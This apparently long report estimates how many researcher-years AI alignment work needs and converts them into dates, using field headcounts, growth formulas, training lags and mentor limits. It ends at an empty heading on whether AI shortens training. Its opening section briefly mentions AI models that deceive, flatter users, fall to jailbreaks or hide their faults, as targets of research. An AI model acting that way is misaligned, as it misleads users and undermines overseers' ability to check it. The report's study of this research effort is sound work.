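# How long alignment research will take: turning researcher-years into calendar time

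## Turning researcher-years into a date: the terms and the basic sum

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A typical project tries to train away one unwanted behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner addressed ten, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). They used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, to propose the training methods and data.

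Other projects prepare for models that might hide their faults. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, recommended several in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). One is interpretability, which examines a model's internal computations for signs of what it is doing. Another is building "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they have a known fault to practise on. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, separates such experimental work from conceptual work, such as describing how an AI system might cause a disaster or arguing that a particular system is safe enough to use. Experiments cannot settle the conceptual questions, at least not at the time, so people have to judge the answers by thinking and arguing.

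The most dangerous AI systems do not exist yet, but companies are trying to build more capable ones quickly, so alignment research may not finish in time. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned. He worries about later ones, whose work people will no longer be able to check directly, and warns that "we might not have enough time to do everything at the very end". Carlsmith fears that AI will speed up the building of more capable AI while safety work is still limited by human researchers, who are few and slow by comparison.

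### The terms

People who estimate how much alignment research remains often count it in researcher-years. A researcher-year is a year of full-time work by one competent researcher without AI assistance, so two people who each work half-time on a project for a year contribute one researcher-year. A programme's required effort is the estimated number of researcher-years it needs. Its workforce is the number of full-time-equivalent researchers working on it at a given time. Calendar time is the time between its start and finish.

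A deadline is the date by which the research must finish if it is to affect how people build or use dangerous AI systems. Nobody knows that date. People with "short timelines" put it about one to three years away. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from March 2026, assumes five years, reasoning that people should know how to control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) before anyone creates one. It estimates that alignment is perhaps 10% done, which its author admits is a gut feeling, and concludes that a field growing 20% a year would reach only about 25% in five years.

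An estimate of required effort depends on what counts as finished. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) gives the simplest definition, in which work yields no solution until it reaches a threshold and a complete solution once it does. That suits a mathematical proof better than safety engineering, where extra work usually makes a failure less likely but rarely makes it impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* predicts a long final stretch in which researchers know roughly what to do and keep reducing the risk. Carlsmith suggests an earlier endpoint for human researchers, who he argues need not work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves. They could aim first for AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best humans, and use it for the rest. He reasons that this goal cannot be harder than the full one, since an aligned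 superintelligence would itself meet it. Estimates for Carlsmith's goal and for the full problem may therefore differ a great deal without contradicting each other.

### The basic sum

The simplest conversion divides the required effort by the workforce:

calendar time = required effort ÷ workforce

The example from here on is an invented programme that needs 5,000 researcher-years. It begins in December 2026 with 800 researchers, in a field that grows 21% a year. Its longest chain, the longest sequence of steps that have to follow one another, takes 3 years at human speed. Dividing 5,000 researcher-years by 800 researchers gives 6.25 years, which puts the finish in March 2033.

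The same sum gives the number of researchers needed to meet a deadline. To finish by December 2029, the programme would need about 1,670 researchers (5,000 / 3) from its first day. With 800, it would have completed 2,400 of the 5,000 researcher-years by then, a little under half.

For either answer to hold, the workforce has to stay the same size and be fully productive from the start, with work that divides freely and all the equipment it calls for, and AI has to contribute nothing. Each of those assumptions fails in practice:

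- The workforce changes, and if it grows, the programme finishes earlier than the division implies. The 21% in the example is the yearly growth that Stephen McAleese found in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* for technical AI safety research, a field he put at about 600 full-time equivalents.
- New researchers take time to become useful and use up the time of the people who teach them (the delay is the training lag), which makes the finish later than growth alone would suggest.
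- Serial work, the steps that must follow one another, does not go faster with more people, so a large workforce finishes later than the division says.
- Researchers may lack the computing power for their experiments, or access to the models they most need to study, and either shortage pushes the finish back.
- AI systems can speed up researchers or do some of the research themselves, which brings the finish forward.

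These corrections differ greatly in size. Jan Leike, when he led alignment work at OpenAI, hoped for automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week", as *Could we automate AI alignment research?* quotes him. At even 1,000 researcher-years a week, the division gives five weeks for the example, but its longest chain of steps would still take 3 years unless the AI systems also shortened the individual steps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the general point that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing the work, coordinating it and combining the results.

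Sections 2 to 6 assume no help from AI, so their dates are for human researchers working alone. The estimates include AI labour from section 7 onward.

### Counting effort and workforce in the same unit

Dividing 5,000 by 800 only makes sense if both numbers count the same kind of researcher-year. Suppose the estimator who arrived at 5,000 had experienced researchers in mind, while the 800 includes doctoral students and recent arrivals, so the average member of the workforce does half as much in a year. The workforce is then equivalent to 400 experienced researchers, and the programme takes 5,000 / 400 = 12.5 years, finishing in June 2039, six years later than in the first sum. If instead each of the 800 does twice as much as the researcher the estimator had in mind, the programme takes a little over 3 years. A factor-of-two mismatch in the unit changes the calendar time by a factor of two,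 and it is easy to miss because both figures carry the same label.

Tools cause a similar problem. If someone says in 2026 that a comparable project took their team ten years of work, the team probably used AI assistants, whereas a team described in early 2022 mostly worked without them. Suppose, for illustration, that assistants doubled what the 2026 team got done. The project then took ten years of assisted work but twenty researcher-years in the sense defined above. An estimate that uses the figure of ten and also adds an AI speed-up for the workforce counts the same help twice, which makes the date too early. The date will be too late if the estimate uses an effort figure from 2022 and assumes that the 2026 workforce has no AI assistance.

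Estimates also differ in who they count as a researcher. McAleese estimated staff numbers for known AI safety organisations, mostly from their team pages, LinkedIn and published work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also counts a share of anyone who spends more than a quarter of their time on safety. It estimates that between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years of alignment work have been done to date, and much of that range comes from disagreement over how far to scale up McAleese's numbers. Both definitions are defensible, but dividing an effort figure that includes part-time contributors by a workforce that leaves them out gives a date that is too late.

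The researcher-years in this report are years of people's work. Economists who study innovation often use a different measure. They divide total spending on research and development by what a scientist earns and call the result the "effective number of researchers"; the OECD points out that readers from outside the field often miss the difference between this and a headcount. If a laboratory spends $40 million a year, half on 100 scientists at $200,000 each and half on computers, it has 100 researchers by headcount and 200 by the economists' measure. That measure is sensible for studying how much research a country gets for its money, but here it would count computers twice, because section 5 separately considers whether researchers have enough computing power.

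The unit problem is hardest if, as some people think, alignment needs a new theoretical idea that most current projects, however well done, will not supply. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* likens alignment, on this view, to the P versus NP problem, an open question in mathematics that few people are able or inclined to work on. It calls the view a little implausible but does not rule it out. If the view were right, most of the 800 people would not count toward the workforce. If only 80 counted, the same 5,000 researcher-years would take 62.5 years.

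### One estimate, many dates

So far the 5,000 has been a fixed number, but real estimates of required effort are much less certain. The Global Priorities Project describes problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, and alignment looks like one of them. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares it with making steam engines safe, at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and with the whole of rocketry up to the Moon landings, at about 3.5 million, and guesses that alignment falls somewhere between. A chatbot produced both estimates, so they are useful for little more than showing how wide the range is. At the low steam-engine figure, 800 people would need about 19 years, and at the rocketry figure they would need more than 4,000.

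People in the field disagree just as widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough, a view that implies little effort remains. The article's own view is that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

An effort range turns into a range of dates, and with one more assumption it gives a chance of finishing by each date. The Global Priorities Project suggests treating every doubling of effort between a lower bound *x* and an upper bound *y* as equally likely to be the one that brings success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* starts from the same assumption. The chance that *z* researcher-years are enough is then

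ln(*z*/*x*) ÷ ln(*y*/*x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the 5,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so that *x* is 500 and *y* is 50,000. A steady workforce of 800 gives these results:

| Date | Researcher-years done | Chance the programme has finished |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | 800 | 10% |
| December 2029 | 2,400 | 34% |
| March 2033 | 5,000 | 50% |
| June 2039 | 10,000 | 65% |
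| December 2051 | 20,000 | 80% |
| June 2089 | 50,000 | 100% |

The March 2033 date from the simple division is now only the date by which the chance of finishing reaches 50%. Doubling the workforce halves the time in the simple division, but here going from 800 researchers to 1,600 raises the chance of finishing by December 2029 from 34% to 49%, and any doubling within the range adds the same 15 points. For someone with a near deadline, being wrong about the required effort can easily matter more than being wrong about the number of researchers. The Global Priorities Project calls its assumption crude, and the bounds in the table are invented, like the rest of the example, so the percentages illustrate the method and are not forecasts. Later sections return to a single figure of 5,000 researcher-years, because the effect of each correction is easier to see when the required effort is fixed.

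The table also assumes that enough work will solve the problem. Anyone who doubts that can multiply each percentage by the probability that a solution is within reach. Some people put that probability close to zero. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but that without the chance to build a superintelligence, get it wrong and try again, even three hundred years of theory would very likely end in the wrong answer. On that view, researchers need chances to retry, which more years of work cannot supply, so no estimate of required effort can be converted into a date.

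## Count the researchers and project the field's growth

The simple division used a constant workforce of 800. But the field has been growing, so it adds more researcher-years each year than it did the year before. To account for this, an estimate needs the workforce's starting size and yearly growth rate, and nobody knows either number well.

### How many people do this work

The most detailed public count is still Stephen McAleese's, from September 2025. He listed 70 technical AI safety organisations, 68 of them active, and estimated that the active ones had 620 full-time-equivalent staff. He found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up the results. He told a reader that the staff figure for each one was ultimately "an intuitive guess".

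The largest organisation on the list is the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and more than half of the organisations have five people or fewer. Not everyone listed does alignment research, since the list includes AI security companies, a forecasting group and a programme that trains new researchers. One organisation appeared twice, and a second version of the post gives 604 people at 67 organisations. McAleese also counted about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, who should not be counted as part of the alignment workforce.

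Most of McAleese's critics thought his count was too low. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group in Berkeley, objected that McAleese had counted only the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This left out many academics who do the same work without the label, and the list also omitted many Chinese groups. It gave the researcher's own centre 10 technical staff when it had about 18. The researcher accepted that some staff at safety organisations do other things, which inflates the count, but expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed that he had used staff at safety organisations as a stand-in for the whole field, which leaves out part-time contributors elsewhere.

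Safety staff at the AI companies are especially hard to count. Mint's column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (March 2026) reports that Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. McAleese counts 85 at the first three companies and has no entry for xAI. Glass.ai used a much wider definition that included people who protect users' mental health, outsiders who report bugs for a reward, and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called its estimate too low, and none gave its own figure.

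Other estimates are several times higher than McAleese's. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "only a few thousand", including those working on policy and on risks other than misalignment. Benjamin Todd, one of the charity's founders, is "pretty confident" from his knowledge of the organisations that the number working on misalignment alone is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. The charity has commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster with a strong record but has not published them.

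Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count in 2026. If the field grows 21% a year from his figure of 620 people in September 2025, it will have about 790 in December 2026, close to the 800 in the example. The example therefore puts roughly the whole projected field on a single programme. A real programme would get only some of these people, though it might also get some he missed.

### How fast the field is growing

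McAleese's 21% growth rate comes from the exponential curve that best fits his series for 2010 to 2025. The early figures are weak because he assumed each organisation had its present staff from the year it started. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. One reader who knew the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in total, compared with about 50 in the series, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

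Assuming that each organisation's staff stays constant puts too many people in the early years, which makes the growth curve too flat. It also means that all growth comes from new organisations. The organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to about 400 people, so the list implies growth of only about 16% a year since then. In his 2022 analysis, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation's staff rose in a straight line from zero, and got a fitted growth rate of 28%.

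Counts that people made at the time don't rely on guesses about the past. McAleese counted about 300 technical researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, which is growth of 26% a year. Some of that increase may come from organisations that existed in 2022 but that he found only later; he says the newer list includes more organisations. Other estimates from 2022 were 100 to 200 people. Growth from 150 to 620 would be about 60% a year, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the 2022 count.

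Counting research papers provides a check that does not depend on lists of organisations. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers made up 0.5% of 6,946 papers in 2020 and 6.4% of 20,160 in 2025. Their number grew from roughly 35 to 1,290, about doubling every year.

The yearly doubling in Silva's count of safety papers is good evidence that interest has spread quickly, but weaker evidence of growth in full-time-equivalent researchers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) found that growth in the number of active authors explains nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers, which suggests that more safety papers do mean more people. But a machine-learning researcher who writes one safety paper between other projects adds as much to the count as a full-time specialist who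 also writes one. Much of the increase seems to come from outside the specialist organisations. At three of the largest machine-learning conferences, 5 of the 9 safety papers accepted in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

| Evidence | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| McAleese's 2025 list, change since 2022 | 16% |
| Curve fitted to that list, 2010 to 2025 | 21% |
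| McAleese's separate counts in 2022 and 2025 | 26% |
| 30 people in 2015, 620 in 2025 | 35% |
| 150 people in 2022, 620 in 2025 | 60% |
| Safety papers, from Silva's shares, 2020 to 2025 | about 106% |

For full-time researchers, something between 16% and 35% looks most likely, and 21% is a reasonable, slightly cautious choice.

Growth may also be slowing. One reader thought the 2025 point made McAleese's curves look like S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off. McAleese answered that he had made the count in September, so it missed organisations that would start later in the year. His list has 136 people at organisations that began in 2023, 83 at those from 2024 and 24 at those from 2025. The AI Security Institute accounts for 50 of the 136, and without it the 2023 figure would be 86, close to 2024's. Adding a similar number of people each year would be linear growth, which is slower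 than exponential growth in the long run. But new organisations start small and are hard to find, so the figures for the latest years of any such list will look low.

The field could grow much faster with enough funding. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025, or almost 80% a year. AI safety fellowships expect to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times McAleese's total count, although new researchers take time to become useful.

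### Adding up the work of a growing field

If the workforce grows at a steady rate, the researcher-years it completes are

W = N₀(e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r

where

- W is the number of researcher-years completed;
- N₀ is the workforce at the start;
- T is the time since the start, in years;
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718;
- r is the continuous growth rate, which equals ln(1 + yearly growth).

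For yearly growth of 21%, r is ln(1.21), or about 0.191. It is a little below 0.21 because the growth compounds during the year.

The formula comes from adding up the workforce over time. After *t* years the workforce is N₀e^(rt), and the effort completed is the area under that curve from the start to time T. To find how long a given amount of work takes, multiply both sides by r, divide by N₀, add 1 and take the natural logarithm:

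T = ln(1 + rW ÷ N₀) ÷ r

In the example, rW ÷ N₀ is 0.1906 × 5,000 ÷ 800, or 1.191. Adding 1 gives 2.191, whose natural logarithm is 0.7845, and dividing that by 0.1906 gives 4.1 years. The programme finishes in January 2031, about two years sooner than the March 2033 date from the simple division. By then it has about 1,750 researchers, and nearly a third of the total work takes place in the final year. With no growth the formula would divide by zero, so the simple division applies.

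The table gives the researcher-years that 800 people and their later colleagues complete at four growth rates, and the time they need for 5,000.

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years | Time to reach 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 2,400 | 8,000 | 6.25 years |
| 21% | 881 | 3,238 | 24,000 | 4.1 years |
| 50% | 987 | 4,686 | 112,000 | 3.1 years |
| 100% | 1,154 | 8,079 | 1.2 million | 2.4 years |

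The example could not finish in 2.4 years, because its longest chain takes 3 years. The formula also treats everyone as fully productive from the day they join, which makes the estimates for all the cases with growth somewhat too optimistic.

### Growth matters little at first and a great deal later

Growth of 21% adds only 81 researcher-years in the first year, or about 10%, because people who join at a steady pace through the year work half of it on average. The gain is therefore about half the growth rate. A field that doubles within the year completes 44% more work than one that stays the same size.

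For a near deadline, the starting count matters more than the growth rate. At 21% growth, the 5,000 researcher-years take 6.4 years from a start of 400 people, 4.1 years from 800, 2.5 years from 1,600 and 1.4 years from 3,000. Both 400 and 3,000 are defensible: 400 if only half of the people McAleese counted do relevant work, and 3,000 if Todd's figure in the thousands is right. From a start of 800, raising the growth rate from 21% to 50% saves one year. Moving existing researchers onto the programme in its first month therefore does more for a 2028 deadline than a recruitment drive that adds people over several years.

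Over ten years the order changes. A field that starts with 800 researchers and grows 21% a year completes about 24,000 researcher-years, compared with 8,000 if it stays at 800. A field with no growth would need 2,400 people from the first day to match that. Someone who expects dangerous AI systems in the late 2030s has good reason to fund training and recruitment now.

Growth also makes the finish date less sensitive to errors about the required effort. Suppose again that the estimate of 5,000 researcher-years could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A steady workforce of 800 would need between about 7 months and 62.5 years, a factor of 100. At 21% growth, the range is about 7 months to 13.4 years, a factor of about 23. Nearly all the difference is at the long end, because the field has had time to grow by then. Once a programme is large compared with the starting workforce, doubling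 the required effort adds roughly the time the field takes to double, which is 3.6 years at this rate.

If, as assumed earlier, every doubling of effort in that range is equally likely to bring success, growth of 21% raises the chance of finishing by December 2027 from 10% to 12%, by December 2029 from 34% to 41%, and by December 2036 from 60% to 84%.

### If growth stops

Those long-run gains depend on growth that lasts. When it stops after S years, the calculation splits in two:

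T = S + (W − W_S) ÷ N_S

Here W_S is the work completed by year S and N_S is the workforce at that point, which then stays the same. If the workforce in the example grows 21% a year for two years and then stops growing, it has 1,171 researchers and has completed 1,948 researcher-years. The remaining 3,052 researcher-years take another 2.6 years, so the programme takes 4.6 years instead of 4.1.

A halt in growth delays a larger programme much more. With steady 21% growth, a programme of 50,000 researcher-years takes 13.4 years, but the workforce has to grow past 10,000. If growth stops after five years, the workforce stays at about 2,075 and the programme takes nearly 26 years. The 1.2 million researcher-years in the table are even less plausible, because they require a field of more than 800,000 people by the tenth year.

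The field could stop growing if a major funder withdraws or companies change their priorities. Part of the field depends on very few funders. Among safety papers at the three machine-learning conferences, 120 credit the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and only 10 credit the next most common philanthropic funder. According to Mint, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it within a year.

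### Checking the growth rate against later counts

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, 22% below the 620 he later counted. This gap alone does not show that the field grew faster than he expected, because the newer list also includes more organisations.

A recount in September 2026 would not settle the growth rate either. Starting from 620 people, growth of 16% would give 719, 21% would give 750 and 26% would give 781. The range is only 62 people, less than half the 2022 model's error of 136. By September 2028 the three projections are 968, 1,098 and 1,240, far enough apart for a careful count to support one over the others. That is too late to be much use to a programme with a 2029 deadline.

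A useful recount would use the same inclusion rules as the previous count and report separately on the organisations that appeared in it. Growth is the change in those organisations' staff plus the staff of organisations founded since. The recount should add older organisations that the previous count missed to both years' totals, so that a better search doesn't look like growth.

McAleese's revisions show how large this effect can be. In 2022 he put the 2016 workforce below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. A reader noticed that his revisions to past years always went upward and suggested that the 2025 count might also need to rise by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that he had added organisations and changed his method for past years, so the revisions don't only reflect people he had missed. If the reader is right and every year's count is low by the same proportion, the 21% growth rate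 stays the same but the starting workforce in the example should be 1,200 to 1,600. The 5,000 researcher-years would then take 2.5 to 3.1 years instead of 4.1.

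## Allow for training time and limited mentors

The growth formula leaves out the time it takes to train researchers, which matters most for a decision to grow faster. Most of the people who will keep the field growing at 21% in 2027 are already in training, but anyone newly recruited in December 2026 has to start from the beginning.

### From application to independent research

Many newcomers begin with a short course. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, trains engineers for alignment work in four to five weeks, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). The next step is usually a mentored fellowship, in which the newcomer does one project under an experienced researcher. The fellowships on Larkin's map last from 10 weeks to five months. The largest technical fellowship, run by the nonprofit MATS, lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a 6- to 12-month extension,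 and more than 80% of applicants get one.

Applicants can wait longer for a fellowship to start than the fellowship itself lasts. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS closed applications on 18 January, finished sending decisions in early April and started in June. A fellow who took the extension would finish between March and September 2027, 14 to 20 months after the application deadline. OpenAI's new fellowship has a similar calendar, with a 3 May deadline for research that runs from 14 September to 5 February (Help Net Security, *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*, 2026).

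The job search comes next. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. It describes a candidate who went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role, yet posts often stay empty for months.

A doctorate takes much longer, usually about five years, although doctoral students do research throughout.

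None of these stages guarantees that a trainee will become an independent researcher. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work alone or does well only under close supervision.

### How many people get through

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the selection data, reports that about 120 applicants (5.5%) received offers and another 63 were put on a waiting list. The programme had 100 mentors.

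The Anthropic Fellows Program began with a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. The current version lasts four months. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. That is probably more than 50 people, compared with the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at the company in September 2025. Larkin cites an acceptance rate near 1.6% from more than 2,000 applications. Not every fellow does alignment research. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* lists separate tracks for machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning and economics.

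The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish fellowships in 2026 comes from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published work on hiring in the field. The review also reports that many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants and that many take fewer people than they have room for. Fellowships could therefore easily admit more people, but it is harder to say whether those people would become good researchers, because selection is so noisy. In the MATS data, application materials explain at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rate applicants. A coding test helped predict who got in but not who did well.

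People who know MATS disagree about whether the quality of its fellows has fallen as the programme has grown. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, one critic called the decline obvious and said that half of recent fellows could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd replied that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently risen. Someone who was a fellow in both an early and a recent cohort guessed that quality had slipped slightly. The later analysis of selection data shows no clear trend, with mentors' average ratings staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Those ratings would not settle the critic's complaint, because he cares more about whether fellows can judge which problems matter than about their skill at experiments.

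The figures for fellows' later careers also need care. In May 2026 MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. In August it reported 75% for those who graduated before 2026, perhaps because some 2025 graduates had not yet found a post. Both figures include people in policy and security. A survey in which 83% to 100% of each cohort reported working at AI safety organisations is less useful because MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer.

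Some of these people would have joined the field anyway. Kidd has written that MATS aims more to speed up people already heading into safety research than to convert others, because training a researcher from scratch takes a long time and many drop out. In the alumni survey, 32 people said MATS improved their research or technical skill, but 30 cited a stronger résumé, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a mentor's reference. A fellowship that mostly helps capable people get hired is useful, but counting its alumni overstates how much it adds to the field's growth.

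### Why mentors are scarce

In the memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that the field lacked research leads, people who can choose a problem and direct others, and that ordinary contributors were much easier to train or hire. He gave the example of Redwood Research, a safety organisation that shrank partly because it could not find or train enough research managers.

Demand looked different a year later, when yams, Jones and colleagues, including Kidd, interviewed 31 people in the field for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. Safety teams at the big AI companies mainly wanted "iterators", experienced people who could work through a backlog of experiments. Growing organisations of 10 to 30 people more often wanted "amplifiers", who manage and support other researchers.

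When MATS repeated the exercise in late 2025 with 23 interviews, the main constraint had become a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can take only a few trainees before the quality of supervision drops, so organisations hire people who need almost no supervision, and novices struggle to get hired even where there is money to hire them. Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal rules limited their headcount. These are one interviewer's impressions and not a statistical survey, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reached the same conclusion from a wider set of documents.

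### A cap on growth

If new researchers need mentors, and mentors come from the existing workforce, the field can grow only so fast:

yearly growth = m × t × s − d

where

- m is the share of researchers who mentor;
- t is the number of trainees each mentor brings to independence in a year;
- s is the share of those trainees who stay in alignment research;
- d is the share of existing researchers who leave each year.

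Suppose 10% of researchers mentor, each mentor takes on 4 trainees a year, and 60% of the trainees stay. New researchers then add 24% to the workforce in a year, and if 5% of existing researchers leave, the field grows 19%. In the example, which starts with 800 researchers, 80 mentors train 320 people, 192 of them stay, and 40 existing researchers leave, so the workforce after a year is 952.

The inputs are assumptions, but the MATS figures help to judge them. With 120 fellows and 100 mentors, MATS had 1.2 fellows per mentor. It is moving to three programmes a year, so a mentor who took part in all three would have 3.6. Four is therefore generous, especially since many fellows are not independent after 12 weeks. But mentors vary a lot, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows over the years, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The 60% comes from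 the 75% who stay in AI safety or security, assuming four in five of them do alignment research. The 5% is a guess.

With two trainees per mentor instead of four, growth falls to 7%. If 20% of researchers mentor, it rises to 43%. Sustaining 50% growth would require about 23% of researchers to mentor.

The 320 trainees are far fewer than the 2,000 or more people finishing fellowships in 2026. If 2,000 became independent and 60% stayed, an 800-person field would grow 145% in a year, even after subtracting departures. No count has shown growth that fast, though none yet covers 2026. Most fellows probably get less supervision than the formula assumes, or don't become independent alignment researchers. MATS plans to grow tenfold again, according to BlueDot Stories, a podcast that interviewed Kidd. At the current ratio of fellows to mentors, that would take 1,000 mentors, more than the example's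 whole workforce of 800.

The formula also assumes that new researchers soon become mentors. If none did, the same 80 people would keep producing 192 researchers a year. The workforce would reach 1,234 after three years instead of 1,348, and growth in the third year would be under 13%.

Mentoring also takes research time. MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and those at the Alignment Research Center, a theory group in Berkeley, often get two or three. A mentor with four trainees, at one to three hours each, would spend 10% to 30% of a 40-hour week in meetings, not counting time spent reading drafts. For 80 mentors, that is 8 to 24 researcher-years a year, at most 3% of the 881 that the field would otherwise complete in its first year. MATS reduces the load with research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and obstacles. *Talent Constraints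 in AI Safety* says that good research managers need not be great researchers but are particularly hard to find.

Mentors are often the field's best researchers, so an hour of their time may be worth several hours of an average researcher's. Even if it is worth five, mentoring takes the equivalent of only 120 average researcher-years, which the 192 people who stay would make up in the following year. If the deadline is one year away, the only return is the work trainees do while they learn. To make up for the 24 researcher-years mentors spend, each of the 320 trainees would have to do 7.5% as much useful work as a competent researcher. If mentors' time is worth five times as much, that rises to 37.5%, which is a lot to expect from a novice. A mentor with a one-year deadline should probably take very few trainees.

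### Putting the lag into the example

Suppose the field decides in December 2026 to raise its annual growth from 21% to 50%, and that the extra people take a year to become useful. The first year still delivers 881 researcher-years. The workforce has then reached 968, and two years of 50% growth add 2,984 researcher-years, for a total of about 3,865 by December 2029. Without the lag, the total would be 4,686. The table gives the result for other lags.

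| Lag before growth rises to 50% | Researcher-years after 3 years | Time to reach 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,686 | 3.1 years |
| 1 year | 3,865 | 3.5 years |
| 2 years | 3,392 | 3.8 years |
| Growth stays at 21% | 3,238 | 4.1 years |

Faster growth adds 1,448 researcher-years over three years, but a one-year training lag removes 821 of them, or 57%. A novice needs about two years for selection, a fellowship, an extension and a job search. With a two-year lag, the programme finishes only about four months sooner than it would at 21% growth.

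Even when the workforce grows at a steady 21% a year, about 17% of its members joined during the past year. If each newcomer does half as much as an established researcher in that first year, the effective workforce is about 9% smaller than the headcount, and the 5,000 researcher-years take 4.4 years instead of 4.1.

### Which routes are fast enough

The quickest way to add researchers is to move people who already have most of the skills. An AI company can reassign its own machine-learning staff, who already know its code and models, without advertising a post or arranging a visa. The hiring managers in MATS's 2025 interviews said that the engineers who build safety methods into products come mostly from within the company, because the work needs years of software experience and knowledge of internal systems.

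Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how long reassigned staff take to become useful at alignment research, and the indirect evidence is thin. The Anthropic fellowship suggests that able people, some with no machine-learning experience, can usually produce publishable work within four months under close mentorship. Larkin lists an Anthropic residency for established technical leaders that lasts from six weeks to six months. The MATS residency, which opened in August 2026 and includes a track for experienced researchers from neighbouring fields, lasts 6 to 24 months. The programmes' designers chose these lengths, so they reflect what experienced people expect, not how long the change takes. Reassigned engineers will probably be able to contribute to a project somebody else has planned before they can choose projects well, so they will also need research leads.

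The table compares what 100 people who start in December 2026 would add if they contribute nothing during the lag and a full researcher-year each year after it. The lags are assumptions, as are the retention rates of 60% for novices and 100% for the other groups.

| Route | Assumed lag | By December 2027 | By December 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning staff reassigned within a company | 3 months | 75 | 275 |
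| Researchers from other fields, including new PhDs | 12 months | 0 | 200 |
| Novices through a fellowship and extension | 18 months | 0 | 90 |
| Students starting a doctorate | 5 years | 0 | 0 |

The zeros for doctoral students are too low, because a student can publish useful work long before finishing. Students near the end of a doctorate belong in the same group as the researchers from other fields, and can be even quicker if their thesis is close to alignment.

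Only reassignment adds much in the first year. Moving 200 people onto the programme would add 150 researcher-years by December 2027, more than the 106 gained by an immediate and implausible jump to 50% growth. It would also give the 80 mentors an average of 2.5 newcomers each, leaving them less time for novices. Experienced people outside the companies could start contributing nearly as quickly as reassigned staff if organisations hired them faster. The eight-month hiring process shows how much of their delay can come from recruitment, although most of the people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* came from fields such as policy, law and operations rather than machine learning.

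Training novices helps more if the deadline is in the 2030s, but some will use the training outside alignment. One commenter on Kidd's essay had helped to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment group, between 2018 and 2020. His clearest effect on anyone was that a participant left another job to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. The formula counts that person only as a trainee who didn't stay, but such work can also bring the deadline closer.

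### Whether AI shortens the training

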